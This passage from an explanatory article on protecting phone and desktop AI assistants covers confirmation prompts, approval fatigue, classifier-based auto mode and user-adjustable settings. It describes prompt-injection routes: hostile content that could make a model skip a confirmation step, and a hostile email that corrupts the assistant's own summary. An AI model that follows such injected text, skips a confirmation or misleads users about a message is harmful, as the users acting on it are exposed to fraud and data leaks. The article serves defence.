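Asking the user for confirmation probably protects payments better than it prevents data leaks, because a payment has an obvious point at which to ask. Data can leak through a web search or a file shared slightly too widely, where neither the model nor the user recognises a decision to confirm. Because the confirmation policy is itself an instruction to the model, an attack that controls the model might also make it skip the confirmation.

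### Approval fatigue

People who face many permission requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is easier for a programmer at a desk than for someone driving.

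When attacks are rare, users can easily get into the habit of approving requests without reading them. Someone whose assistant asks for approval 20 times a day will answer 7,300 requests in a year. If one of them comes from an attacker, a user who approves everything unread will be right 7,299 times and won't learn from those approvals to look more closely.

Older evidence from web browsers suggests that warning fatigue isn't inevitable. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings, which were often false alarms, but only about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings. The same people can ignore one kind of warning and obey another, so an assistant should ask for confirmation rarely, and mainly when an action is hard to reverse or outside text may have prompted it.

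Anthropic has largely stopped relying on constant user approval in Claude Code. The default is now auto mode, in which classifiers check incoming content and outgoing tool calls, and block calls that look dangerous. Users face fewer interruptions, but they now depend on the classifiers' accuracy instead of their own attention. That is probably a good trade for routine file edits. For an irreversible payment, an approval request that appears once a month and shows the true recipient still seems worth the interruption.

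### False answers that break no rule

Better training and filtering make all the attacks in earlier sections less likely to succeed, including those that only change what the assistant says, but they cannot guarantee that the next attack will fail. Permissions and data labels can rule out certain actions, but they do almost nothing to prevent harm caused by the answer itself.

CaMeL would also not have stopped SafeBreach's false message from a manager, which used only the tool the user had asked for. CaMeL's stated scope excludes attacks that change only the text shown to the user, such as a hostile email that corrupts its own summary. The model that reads the email has no tools, but it can still produce a false summary, and the user may then act on it with their full authority.

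Software can narrow the problem by handling some facts without the model. A phone already has the sender of each notification on record, so ordinary code could announce the sender's name and read the message word for word. An assistant could also show a summary beside the original. Neither measure works when the user needs many messages combined into one answer, such as an account of a late delivery drawn from forty emails, because few people would check all forty.

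### What users can switch off

Users can remove sources and sinks, even though they can't retrain a model. The earlier count of thirty routes was based on five sources and six sinks. Turning off access to notifications and the screen leaves three sources, and unlinking home devices leaves five sinks, so these three changes reduce the count to 3 × 5 = 15.

| Setting | What it prevents | What the user gives up |
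|---|---|---|
| Turn off the Google app's access to notifications in Android | Gemini reading hostile text in incoming messages | Hearing messages read aloud |
| Turn off the assistant's access to screen content in Android | The assistant receiving the open app's text or a screenshot when it starts | Questions about what is on the screen |
| Disconnect Utilities in Gemini | Gemini opening apps and web addresses on the phone | Voice control of apps and media |
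| Unlink home devices, or at least locks and windows | Physical effects in the home | Controlling them through the assistant |
| Let Google Calendar add invitations only from known senders | Strangers' event titles arriving automatically | Automatic entries for a new client or doctor |
| Set Claude's command and deletion tools to "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Those tools running unasked | Unattended work |
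| Leave agent features off in Windows, as they are by default | Agents working in the user's personal folders | Copilot Actions |
| Review saved memories and delete unfamiliar ones | False entries affecting later conversations | A few minutes now and then |

For Siri, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's guide explains how to limit what it can access in each app.

Which of these defences are worth the inconvenience depends on which features the person uses. Someone who has never asked Gemini to open the shutters loses nothing by unlinking them. Restricting the tools for sending, paying, deleting and unlocking is usually less inconvenient than restricting what the assistant can read, because people ask questions more often than they ask for those actions.

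Switching something off also depends on the setting working, which it did not in the lock-screen fault of July 2026.
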